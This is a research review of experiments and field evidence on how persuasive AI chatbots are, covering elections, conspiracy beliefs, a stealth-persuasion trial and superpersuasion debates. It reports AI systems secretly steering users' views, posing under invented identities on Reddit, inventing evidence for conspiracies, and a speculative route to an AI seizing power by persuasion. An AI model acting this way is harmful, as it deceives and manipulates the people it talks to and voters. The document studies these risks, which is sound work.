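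The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to a Cornell University release reposted by The Good Men Project. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points. Chatbots had little effect on people who already supported their candidate. According to Rand, in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in 25 people in the US experiment and one in ten in the Canadian and Polish experiments changed their voting intention. About a third of the US effect remained after a month. Americans may have moved less because they already knew a lot about both candidates, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

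Arguments about policy were more persuasive than arguments about personality. Models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

The conversations had a larger effect than traditional video advertisements, according to Simon. Zhongren Chen and colleagues made a direct comparison by randomly assigning people to watch a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement or chat with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that the two were almost equally persuasive across three political issues. That experiment concerned policies, while Lin and colleagues studied candidates, so neither result settles whether a chatbot is generally more persuasive than a good advertisement.

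The participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. A reputation for bias may matter more than an open attempt to persuade. ChatGPT was less effective at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

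Apart from the money offered to politicians, the results so far in this section concern people's stated opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) measured their actions. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 UK adults either discussed a real petition with a frontier model or had a neutral chat. The eight petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

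The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus payment.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instruction, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. With so few points to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation.

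In the first experiment, telling models to concentrate on facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it was about as good as the others at getting signatures. In the second, the same instruction was the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan exactly when and how they would act, at 21.2.

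One possible reason, from the researchers' exploratory analysis, is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. For example, good evidence might raise someone's rating of a petition from 20 out of 100 to 40, which is a large change in opinion but still not enough for them to sign. A reminder might get someone who already rates it at 90, but has never got round to signing, to sign without changing their rating.

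A study that finds one method better at changing opinions therefore can't show which method would win more votes or donations. The same limit applies to studies comparing AI with people, or facts with stories. People may change their opinions a lot without acting on them, and a chatbot that barely changes opinions could still get many sympathisers to act. The donation test, in which AI outperformed professional canvassers, is valuable partly because it measured behaviour directly, though giving away part of a small bonus and signing a petition are both small commitments.

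### Does truth have an advantage?

In 2024, Costello and colleagues used AI to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, which suggested that AI could help persuade people of the truth. In June 2026, Science issued an expression of concern about their paper, a notice warning readers of possible problems. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its analysis code applied participant screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers investigated after learning that some of the published figures were hard to reproduce, then reported the problems to the journal. They say a corrected analysis gives results that are similar in size, in the same direction and still statistically significant. Science was checking that analysis when it issued the notice.

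No correction seems to have followed by early December 2026, so exact figures from that paper, including the 16.8-point reduction, remain provisional. Other experiments support the basic finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* also reports a substantial reduction, in an experiment with 1,224 people who believed such theories.

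Those experiments tested persuasion in only one direction. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested both. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version was about as persuasive in both directions, and its safeguards almost never stopped it from promoting a conspiracy theory. The experiments had no control group, but people's answers drifting on their own could hardly explain large changes in opposite directions.

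Arguing against a conspiracy theory did produce more very large changes in belief than arguing for one. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation that immediately corrected the false claims also reversed the harm, bringing average belief below where it had started.

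Truth had a clearer advantage when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the theories it promoted by just 4.6 points, but still lowered belief in those it argued against by 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, and often argued against the theory instead as it set out the facts. Even when it argued for the theory, it was less convincing than it was without the instruction.

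The AI system's remaining success came largely from true statements arranged to mislead, like a list of real side effects that gives a patient a false picture of a medicine's risk. Fact-checking each sentence would not expose the deception. So a persuader can make a false belief more convincing without lying, although being allowed to lie makes this easier.

The fourth experiment used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence:

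| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |

Claude raised belief about as much as Grok did, but its share of false claims was half as large. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, though three of the four models did not.

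People were more careful about what they would say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote mock social media posts before and after their conversations. The share willing to publish a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after participants heard the case against it. After they heard the case for it, the share rose by at most 9 points with any model, and that increase could have been due to chance.

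## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

AI persuasion seems to be much weaker in everyday life than in studies that pay people to talk to an AI, though few studies have measured it properly. The best evidence is a 2026 field experiment in which a chatbot quietly argued against its users' views for eight weeks and barely changed those views. Election campaigns and covert influence operations have also used AI, but without control groups, so their results are much harder to interpret.

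### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Most experiments pay people to discuss a subject with a chatbot that argues about it openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that slips arguments into conversations about other things, as one might if its owner secretly told it to promote a policy. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, participants just got used to it, earning money for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

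The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of basic income when the chance arose | Neutral |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the user's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Neutral |

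Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is easy to bring up when someone asks about jobs, money or AI. They told the stealth chatbot to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. All participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

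Even so, basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested economic topics to discuss. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention, but the chatbot had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

The two kinds of persuasion had very different effects:

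| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The stealth effect was only just distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, and the effect was statistically significant in a preregistered test for movement in the intended direction only. In seven weekly surveys during the study, the researchers detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

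### Why the stealth arguments did so little

Part of the explanation is exposure, meaning whether a persuasive message reaches a person at all. If the 40% who never saw a mention didn't change their views, the other 60% must have moved by an average of 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues estimate a slightly higher 0.068. They divided by 0.51 instead of 0.6 because some mentions didn't clearly argue the assigned side, and the stealth instruction raised the share of people who received the assigned argument by 51 percentage points.

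The overt conversation's effect was five or six times as large as either figure. Reaching every participant would therefore have at most doubled the stealth effect and closed only about a tenth of the gap.

The stealth arguments were also much shorter. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. If AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, as the laboratory studies suggest, a passing remark leaves little room for it.

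Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while many people in the stealth group had last read an argument days or weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of participants had given the chatbot an opening to raise basic income in the 24 hours before that survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, or two-fifths of the overt effect. When the analysis included openings from the whole previous week, the estimate fell to 0.087. This pattern suggests that the effect fades quickly, although the people in the 24-hour group were not a random sample, since they happened to be talking about money or work that day.

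A pilot in July helps to distinguish the effect of secrecy from that of brevity. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine. A chatbot with a hidden aim can evidently persuade people when they spend a whole conversation on the subject.

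Both models could persuade people in a separate test with 1,000 participants. A single conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the optional one.

Additional persuasive conversations didn't seem to increase the effect, but the experiment was too small to be sure. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities for persuasion had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest opportunities, and were no more persuaded. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the researchers could easily have missed.

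The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them (by about 0.12 standard deviations each), and said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company using stealth persuasion would risk losing customers. However, the stealth group sent about as many messages as everyone else. They were paid for their conversations, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary customers would leave.

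The experiment could have overstated or understated what a real company could achieve. Participants had a financial reason to keep talking, and the researchers picked an issue on which people should be easy to persuade. On the other hand, their instruction was deliberately mild, and they didn't train the models to be more persuasive. They cancelled a follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, which means they didn't measure how long the overt effect lasted.

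### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who didn't know they were in a study. They used GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds, according to Linch. OpenAI also had GPT-4o write arguments in the style of the forum, without posting them, and contractors placed it at about the 78th percentile. The contractors judged the quality of the arguments, so the two rankings measure different things.

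The accounts also used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

The ethical objections are serious. The forum's users had agreed to argue with strangers, but not to take part in an experiment or talk to a machine with an invented life story. Someone who had suffered abuse might have trusted the supposed counsellor's advice. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definitions, the deception was a process harm even if nobody came to believe anything false or damaging about the topic.

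Linch agrees that the study was unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. That is a fair point about the danger, but the lying makes the ranking harder to interpret. A person who invented a suitable identity for every argument might also have changed more minds than most honest users, so we can't tell how much of the AI's success came from skill at arguing and how much from lying.

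The forum is also unusually favourable to persuasion. Its users have written down what they think and asked to hear the other side, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. Still, the result shows that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey when they want to hear opposing arguments.

### Text messages in the 2026 elections

Political campaigns mostly contact people who have not asked for a conversation. During the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots anyway, as another way to make voters feel heard. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

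Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted one million people, 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would stay for at least an hour. Texting can include long gaps, so some of the conversations Tadepalli cites may have contained few messages.

In the US election experiment of Lin and colleagues, about one person in 25 changed their voting intention. If the campaign's long conversations worked as well, they would change the intentions of between 68 and 136 of the original million people. If the same rate applied to everyone who replied at all, the number would be 680. Both estimates could be too high, because people who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate or may only want to complain.

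Other reports give higher and lower reply rates. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, says that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group Defend Our Courts used a virtual assistant to text more than 1.1 million people in support of Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, and received just over 10,000 responses.

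| For every million people texted | Replies | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | 17,000 | 1,700 to 3,400 (an hour or more) |
| Vector Political's estimate | 50,000 to 100,000 | 5,000 to 20,000 (ten or more texts) |
| Wisconsin court election | About 9,000 | Unknown |

Santalucia also told NPR that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. These figures match his percentages if he counted only the longer exchanges as conversations. If he counted every reply, his firm's response rate was about 1%, close to the rate in Wisconsin.

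KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Taylor won by a large margin, but this is little evidence of the chatbot's effect. About 10,000 conversations are unlikely to explain such a large statewide margin, and nobody reported how a comparable group of voters behaved without the texts. A campaign could measure the effect by randomly leaving some voters off its list and comparing their turnout or later survey answers with everyone else's.

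Campaigns also have reasons to keep quiet about these tools. Santalucia said candidates don't want to reveal their methods and aren't sure how the public will react. Campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose a virtual assistant in the first message. Elsewhere, voters may not know they are texting a machine, so it is hard to say how common the practice is.

### The cost of persuading a voter

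AI can hold a conversation for very little money, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people. According to Simon, Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter with language models costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI, or 10,000 without it. The extra voters would be worth having in a close race, but the saving is much smaller than the low price of generating text might suggest.

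The estimate also depends heavily on how many people engage. In the example above, a million texts changed at most 136 voting intentions through long conversations. To keep the cost to $75 per changed intention, the campaign could spend no more than $10,200 in total, or about one cent per text. Shorter exchanges might persuade some people too, which would allow a larger budget. But some of the people persuaded might change back before election day, which would raise the cost of each remaining vote.

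### Covert influence campaigns

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five campaigns, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, according to Tadepalli. Many campaigns used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

OpenAI's reports from 2026 suggest that these groups use AI mainly to save labour. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different parts of the work. In one case in the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and had it polish their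 internal work reports.

Some of the campaigns promoted particular institutions or took sides in policy debates. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of banned accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, reports that the company banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

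Writing posts and managing fake accounts are very different from the long individual conversations in which AI has beaten expert persuaders. A covert campaign can therefore fail to attract an audience even if its model is excellent at changing minds in conversation. The low scores in the first report are also for operations in 2024, so they don't show what newer models could do.

OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own models. A more careful group might avoid detection or run a downloadable model on its own computers. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy operations, although nobody knows how many successful ones are missing.

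### Does no visible effect mean no effect?

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked in politics, its results should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, and about 90% of that came from Republicans, who lost heavily. The polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas they should have underestimated Republicans if the advertisements had produced a late swing.

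This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but much weaker evidence against a small one. If AI advertising could move the whole electorate by 20 points, as one overt conversation moved the hypothetical vote on basic income, somebody would probably have noticed. A small effect is harder to detect because many other things influence elections and polls. Suppose AI advertisements moved voters one point towards Republicans while other late changes moved them five points towards Democrats. The result would be a four-point swing to Democrats, and the advertisements would appear to have failed.

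Velez and colleagues' experiment shows how hard small effects are to detect. They estimated that stealth persuasion changed the hypothetical vote by one percentage point, with a confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points. Even with 2,566 people, random assignment and measurements from before the treatment, they couldn't distinguish that effect from zero. Detecting it in a real election would be harder because analysts have no control group. Velez and colleagues note that a small effect could still matter in a close election.

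The advertisements also differ from the chatbots in the laboratory studies. AI makes a video cheaper to produce, but the video still can't answer a viewer's objections. If it failed to persuade people, that would be weak evidence that conversations with a chatbot fail too.

Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has seen AI persuasion succeed online. He cites the Midas Project's discovery of hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China, and doubts that an anonymous account with a stock slogan changed anyone's mind. He may be right about those accounts, but people notice fake accounts when they are repetitive or clumsy and mistake convincing ones for ordinary people. On r/ChangeMyView, people changed their minds without knowing they were arguing with GPT-4o.

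AI persuasion could be succeeding unnoticed, but this doesn't show that it is common. Someone who believes covert persuasion is widespread could explain away any lack of evidence by saying that the persuaders are too skilled to be caught. Random checks of what chatbots tell different users, and campaigns that leave some voters uncontacted for comparison, would provide better evidence.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

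Simon and Tadepalli both think the main obstacle is attention. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, because a persuader first has to get people to listen, and many of them already have a settled view. Tadepalli points out that participants in experiments volunteer for long conversations and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source, whereas a political canvasser has to start talking before people close the door.

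Most of the evidence suggests that people seldom use chatbots for election information or voting advice. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In two collections of chatbot conversations, between 5% and 18% of queries were political, and people asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgements. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

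Even the researchers struggled to get voters' attention. They invited 4.97 million voters to join a paid study, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Joining a study for several months is a much larger commitment than answering a text, but the low enrollment rate shows how unusual the people in such experiments are.

However, attention can't be the whole explanation if it only means reaching people, because the calculation above showed that the stealth chatbot had little effect even on those it reached. Attention explains the results better if it also includes how long someone concentrates on a subject. The stealth group spent a few sentences on basic income in the middle of another task, while the overt group spent a whole conversation on it.

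There are several replies to the argument. The present figures describe people's habits in 2026, which could change even if the models don't improve. Velez and colleagues expect that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots for more of their daily lives and during elections. A persuader could also concentrate on places where people seek out arguments, such as r/ChangeMyView. Tadepalli himself excludes the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Such an AI could decide what people see without having to interrupt them.

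A more basic disagreement is whether persuasion includes getting people's attention. Linch's definition includes it, along with building relationships and winning arguments. By that definition, a chatbot that can outargue a champion debater but can't get strangers to reply is a mediocre persuader, but its successors might learn to do both. Simon and Tadepalli treat attention as a separate limit that better arguments won't remove. The experiments so far can't settle this because they never tested whether an AI could win people's attention by itself. Researchers either paid people to take part or, on r/ChangeMyView, approached users who had already asked to hear the other side.

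## Could AI become far more persuasive than any human?

It seems possible that an AI could be as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders and work on many people at once, but very unlikely that one could make anybody do anything. People who disagree about the range in between mostly disagree about whether persuasion is limited by the persuader's skill or by the listener. Experiments have barely tested this, because most used one short chat per person.

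### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

Some skills have a ceiling that people soon reach. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. Chess has a much higher ceiling, and programs now beat every human. Sceptics on online forums about AI risk suspect that persuasion has a far lower ceiling than chess, because luck matters so much in social life and people resist hostile persuasion.

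The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who has developed the argument about resistance furthest, argues in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) that well-adapted humans should be vigilant about what others tell them. If messages had usually harmed the people who heard them, evolution would have favoured people who stopped listening, much as cave animals can lose their sight when it's no use to them. Humans still listen, so they must be fairly good at telling useful messages from harmful ones. Mercier calls this "open vigilance" (Wiblin and Harris, 2024, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*). People accept sound arguments and trustworthy sources, and change trivial beliefs much more readily than deeply held ones.

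Mercier (2020) also argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail. His examples range from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns.

The evolutionary argument is incomplete because it concerns harm to the listener, not truth. Someone can be wrong all their life about whether jet fuel weakens steel without being harmed by it. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are vigilant but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. People may also be vigilant about the wrong things when they talk to a machine. A stranger who writes a careful 600-word reply has made an effort, which is some reason to trust them, but a chatbot can produce 600 words with almost no effort. Participants in the contest with experts were poor at telling which persuaders made false claims.

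Humans also evolved to persuade. A commenter on the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that evolution selected much more strongly for persuasion than for mathematics, so AI should surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion. If so, AI may catch up late, but it could still go on to exceed the human level. Evolution also made people good at recognising faces, and software can now do that better than most of us. Listeners' resistance is more likely to set a lasting limit, because every persuader has to work through the listener's mind.

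Another argument is that words alone give little influence over people. A brilliant chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces, and a chatbot similarly lacks much of what people use to influence each other. A mother can persuade her son to send flowers partly because he will have to face her next week, but he can close his laptop on a chatbot. A car salesman can offer a test drive. Prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison, although they have years to try. But a prisoner has only a few guards to persuade, and an AI system can talk to far more people. AI systems can also produce voices, pictures and video, and they can ask a charismatic person for help.

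The sceptics also doubt that great persuaders are as skilled as they seem. Famous politicians usually rise to power only once or twice, which could mean they were the right person at the right time. Steve Jobs was well known for getting people to do what he wanted, but mostly in the business of selling computers and phones. Rasputin gained his influence over the Russian royal couple largely because they believed he could heal their son.

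This is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone gets to try again in a different country or century. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out, so their success wasn't entirely luck. But most people with similar ambitions fail, and a few successes can't show that anyone could repeat them on demand.

People who don't want to change their minds are also hard to persuade. Hypnosis seems to work mainly on people willing to go along with it, and it's much easier to sell a car to someone who already wants one. AI did win over many opponents in the contest with experts, but they had all signed up for a conversation. Much of people's resistance may come earlier, when they ignore a text message or shut the door.

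### What an AI could do that no person can

The argument that AI could become far more persuasive than any human starts from abilities that no human persuader has. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed philosophy paper, draws on computer science to argue that AI will far exceed human persuasive ability within our lifetimes. The evidence is stronger for some of these abilities than for others, so this section considers each one separately.

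An AI can learn from far more conversations than any person could hold. A canvasser might have 10,000 in a career, while a popular chatbot has millions in a day. But a record of a conversation doesn't show whether the person changed their vote a month later, so the AI gets little feedback on the results that matter most. The reply-picking model trained on measured results made open models more persuasive but added little to leading commercial ones. These gains are far smaller than a chess program's advantage over a grandmaster.

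An AI that could accurately simulate a particular person could also try hundreds of arguments on the simulation and use only the best one on the real person. Some forum commenters think the limit on persuasion must be very high, because someone who knew all your inconsistencies could exploit them better than you could. But so far, giving models personal data has barely made them more persuasive. People may differ less in what persuades them than this argument assumes, or current models may use the data poorly.

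Coordination needs less skill in argument. Suppose 100 tenants are considering withholding their rent. Each would join if at least 60 others did, but each expects only 30 to do so, so nobody acts. An AI that falsely told every tenant in private that 70 neighbours had agreed could get all 100 to join without changing anyone's opinion of the landlord. Linch considers self-fulfilling cases like this the most salient form of changing what people think others will do. The trick would fail if the tenants talked to each other first, so it should work best where people are afraid to speak openly or rely on the same AI for news of each other.

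No experiment covered so far has tested this kind of coordination, and a study of one person in one chat can't detect it.

### Levels of superpersuasion

One forum writer has divided persuasive ability into levels, which makes it easier to see how far each argument reaches:

| Level | What the AI could do | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a decent salesman | None, since AI has already reached it |
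| Ordinary human | Match a persuasive acquaintance or the best salesman at a local dealership | It can't offer money, status or company |
| Charismatic leader | Give people goals they would never otherwise have had | Such leaders may owe their success to circumstances |
| Many charismatic leaders at once | Do this to a large number of people, tailored to each and directed at one goal | It needs access to them all, and tailoring may add little |
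| Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Hypnosis needs a willing subject and has limits |
| Total control | Make someone perform any action their body is capable of | The brain may be too complex to predict or steer through words |

Experiments with short text chats already contradict the argument that AI must stay at the bottom of this scale because a chatbot can offer only words. They don't contradict it for relationships or political careers. Mercier's argument matters more at the level of the charismatic leader and above, because giving someone a new purpose in life means changing deeply held beliefs. The argument from luck also applies from that level up.

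An AI that learned from millions of conversations, kept up long relationships and coordinated many voices could have as much influence as many charismatic leaders at once, using a great deal of the same kind of influence they have. The objection that tailoring messages to each person adds little is plausible here. Advertisers and religions already adjust their messages to different groups, and an AI with a separate message for every person may do little better than one with a hundred types of message.

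These abilities give little reason to expect hypnotic power, and total control would require a further ability. People who think total control is possible can point out that every action follows from some state of the brain, so some input might produce that state. Researchers have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to insert proteins into the brain and shine light on it directly. People can also build inputs that make an AI model produce a chosen output, which is easiest when they know the numbers inside the model. Nobody has such numbers for a human brain, and a conversation reveals very little of what goes on in one. Small errors might also quickly ruin a prediction of what a brain will do, as they do with weather forecasts.

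The person who created the scale would be surprised if AI exceeded the level of many charismatic leaders at once. We think that's about right. Linch, who is much more worried about AI persuasion, doesn't rely on AI reaching the higher levels either.

### Would a small advantage be enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain great power with ordinary political skill. Some humans have taken over countries, and an AI could do the same by helping several ambitious people and then concentrating on those who made progress. The post is about an AI seeking power for itself, but a government or company could follow the same strategy.

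Real attempts would not be independent, because early failures can alert the public. If each of 100 attempts had a 1% chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the public noticed after 20 failures and blocked the rest, the chance would be only 18%. The post grew out of a debate with a friend who made a similar objection, that a society pushes back when someone tries to exploit it, whereas a computer can be hacked suddenly.

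Some small-scale evidence suggests that people resist AI persuasion. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead shrank as quiz takers grew warier of it. Rival groups can also use the same tools, which would cancel out part of the advantage.

The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main risk may come more from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content than from how persuasive each message is. Scale only helps if people see the content. In the contest with experts, AI had about one and a half times the effect of elite debaters. If a third fewer people were willing to talk to an AI than to a person, that advantage would disappear, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. An AI could make up for this by contacting more people, but the low reply rates to campaign texts in 2026 suggest that it might have to contact a great many.

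A company whose chatbot people already use is in a much stronger position because it doesn't have to find an audience. Suppose 100 million voters use a chatbot that secretly favours one side of a referendum. The stealth experiment's estimate of one percentage point would amount to a million votes. That estimate was so uncertain that the real number could be zero or more than three million.

A small advantage could therefore be enough to change a close vote if the persuader already has a very large audience. For a persuader without one, finding an audience matters more than being slightly better than a champion debater. Taking over a country is much harder than winning a close vote, and the post's evidence that persuasion could do it is mainly historical cases and reports of "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions after long use of a chatbot. Those cases show that some people are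 very vulnerable, but not that most people would become so as models improve.

### What single chats miss

A human persuader often has months or years to win someone's trust. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, argues that influence can build up over repeated contact and depends on the user and the setting, so testing the model's arguments alone can't measure it. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of research by Gausen's team, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. Two lines of this research concern abilities an AI could use over a long relationship.

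In the institute's largest study of attachment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding a set of numbers to its internal calculations as it wrote. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier chats.

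People soon became less charmed by the warm versions. In the first session they rated them 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way:

| Measure (0 to 100) | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
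| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Relying on the AI, including acting on its advice | +2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 points |

Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end of the month, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The odds of doing so were about twice as high for these people as for those in a separate study who had talked to it once. That comparison wasn't randomised, and the warm versions of the chatbot, taken together, didn't lead to significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

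Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. Many people who used the cold versions showed the same pattern, so the warm versions don't account for the whole figure. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people. Warm versions used for personal conversations produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with cold versions used to discuss politics.

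The effects on attachment were strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest one put people off. The chatbot's memory of earlier chats mostly made no difference, although people clearly noticed it. This is more evidence that knowing about the user adds less than one might expect, at least over a month.

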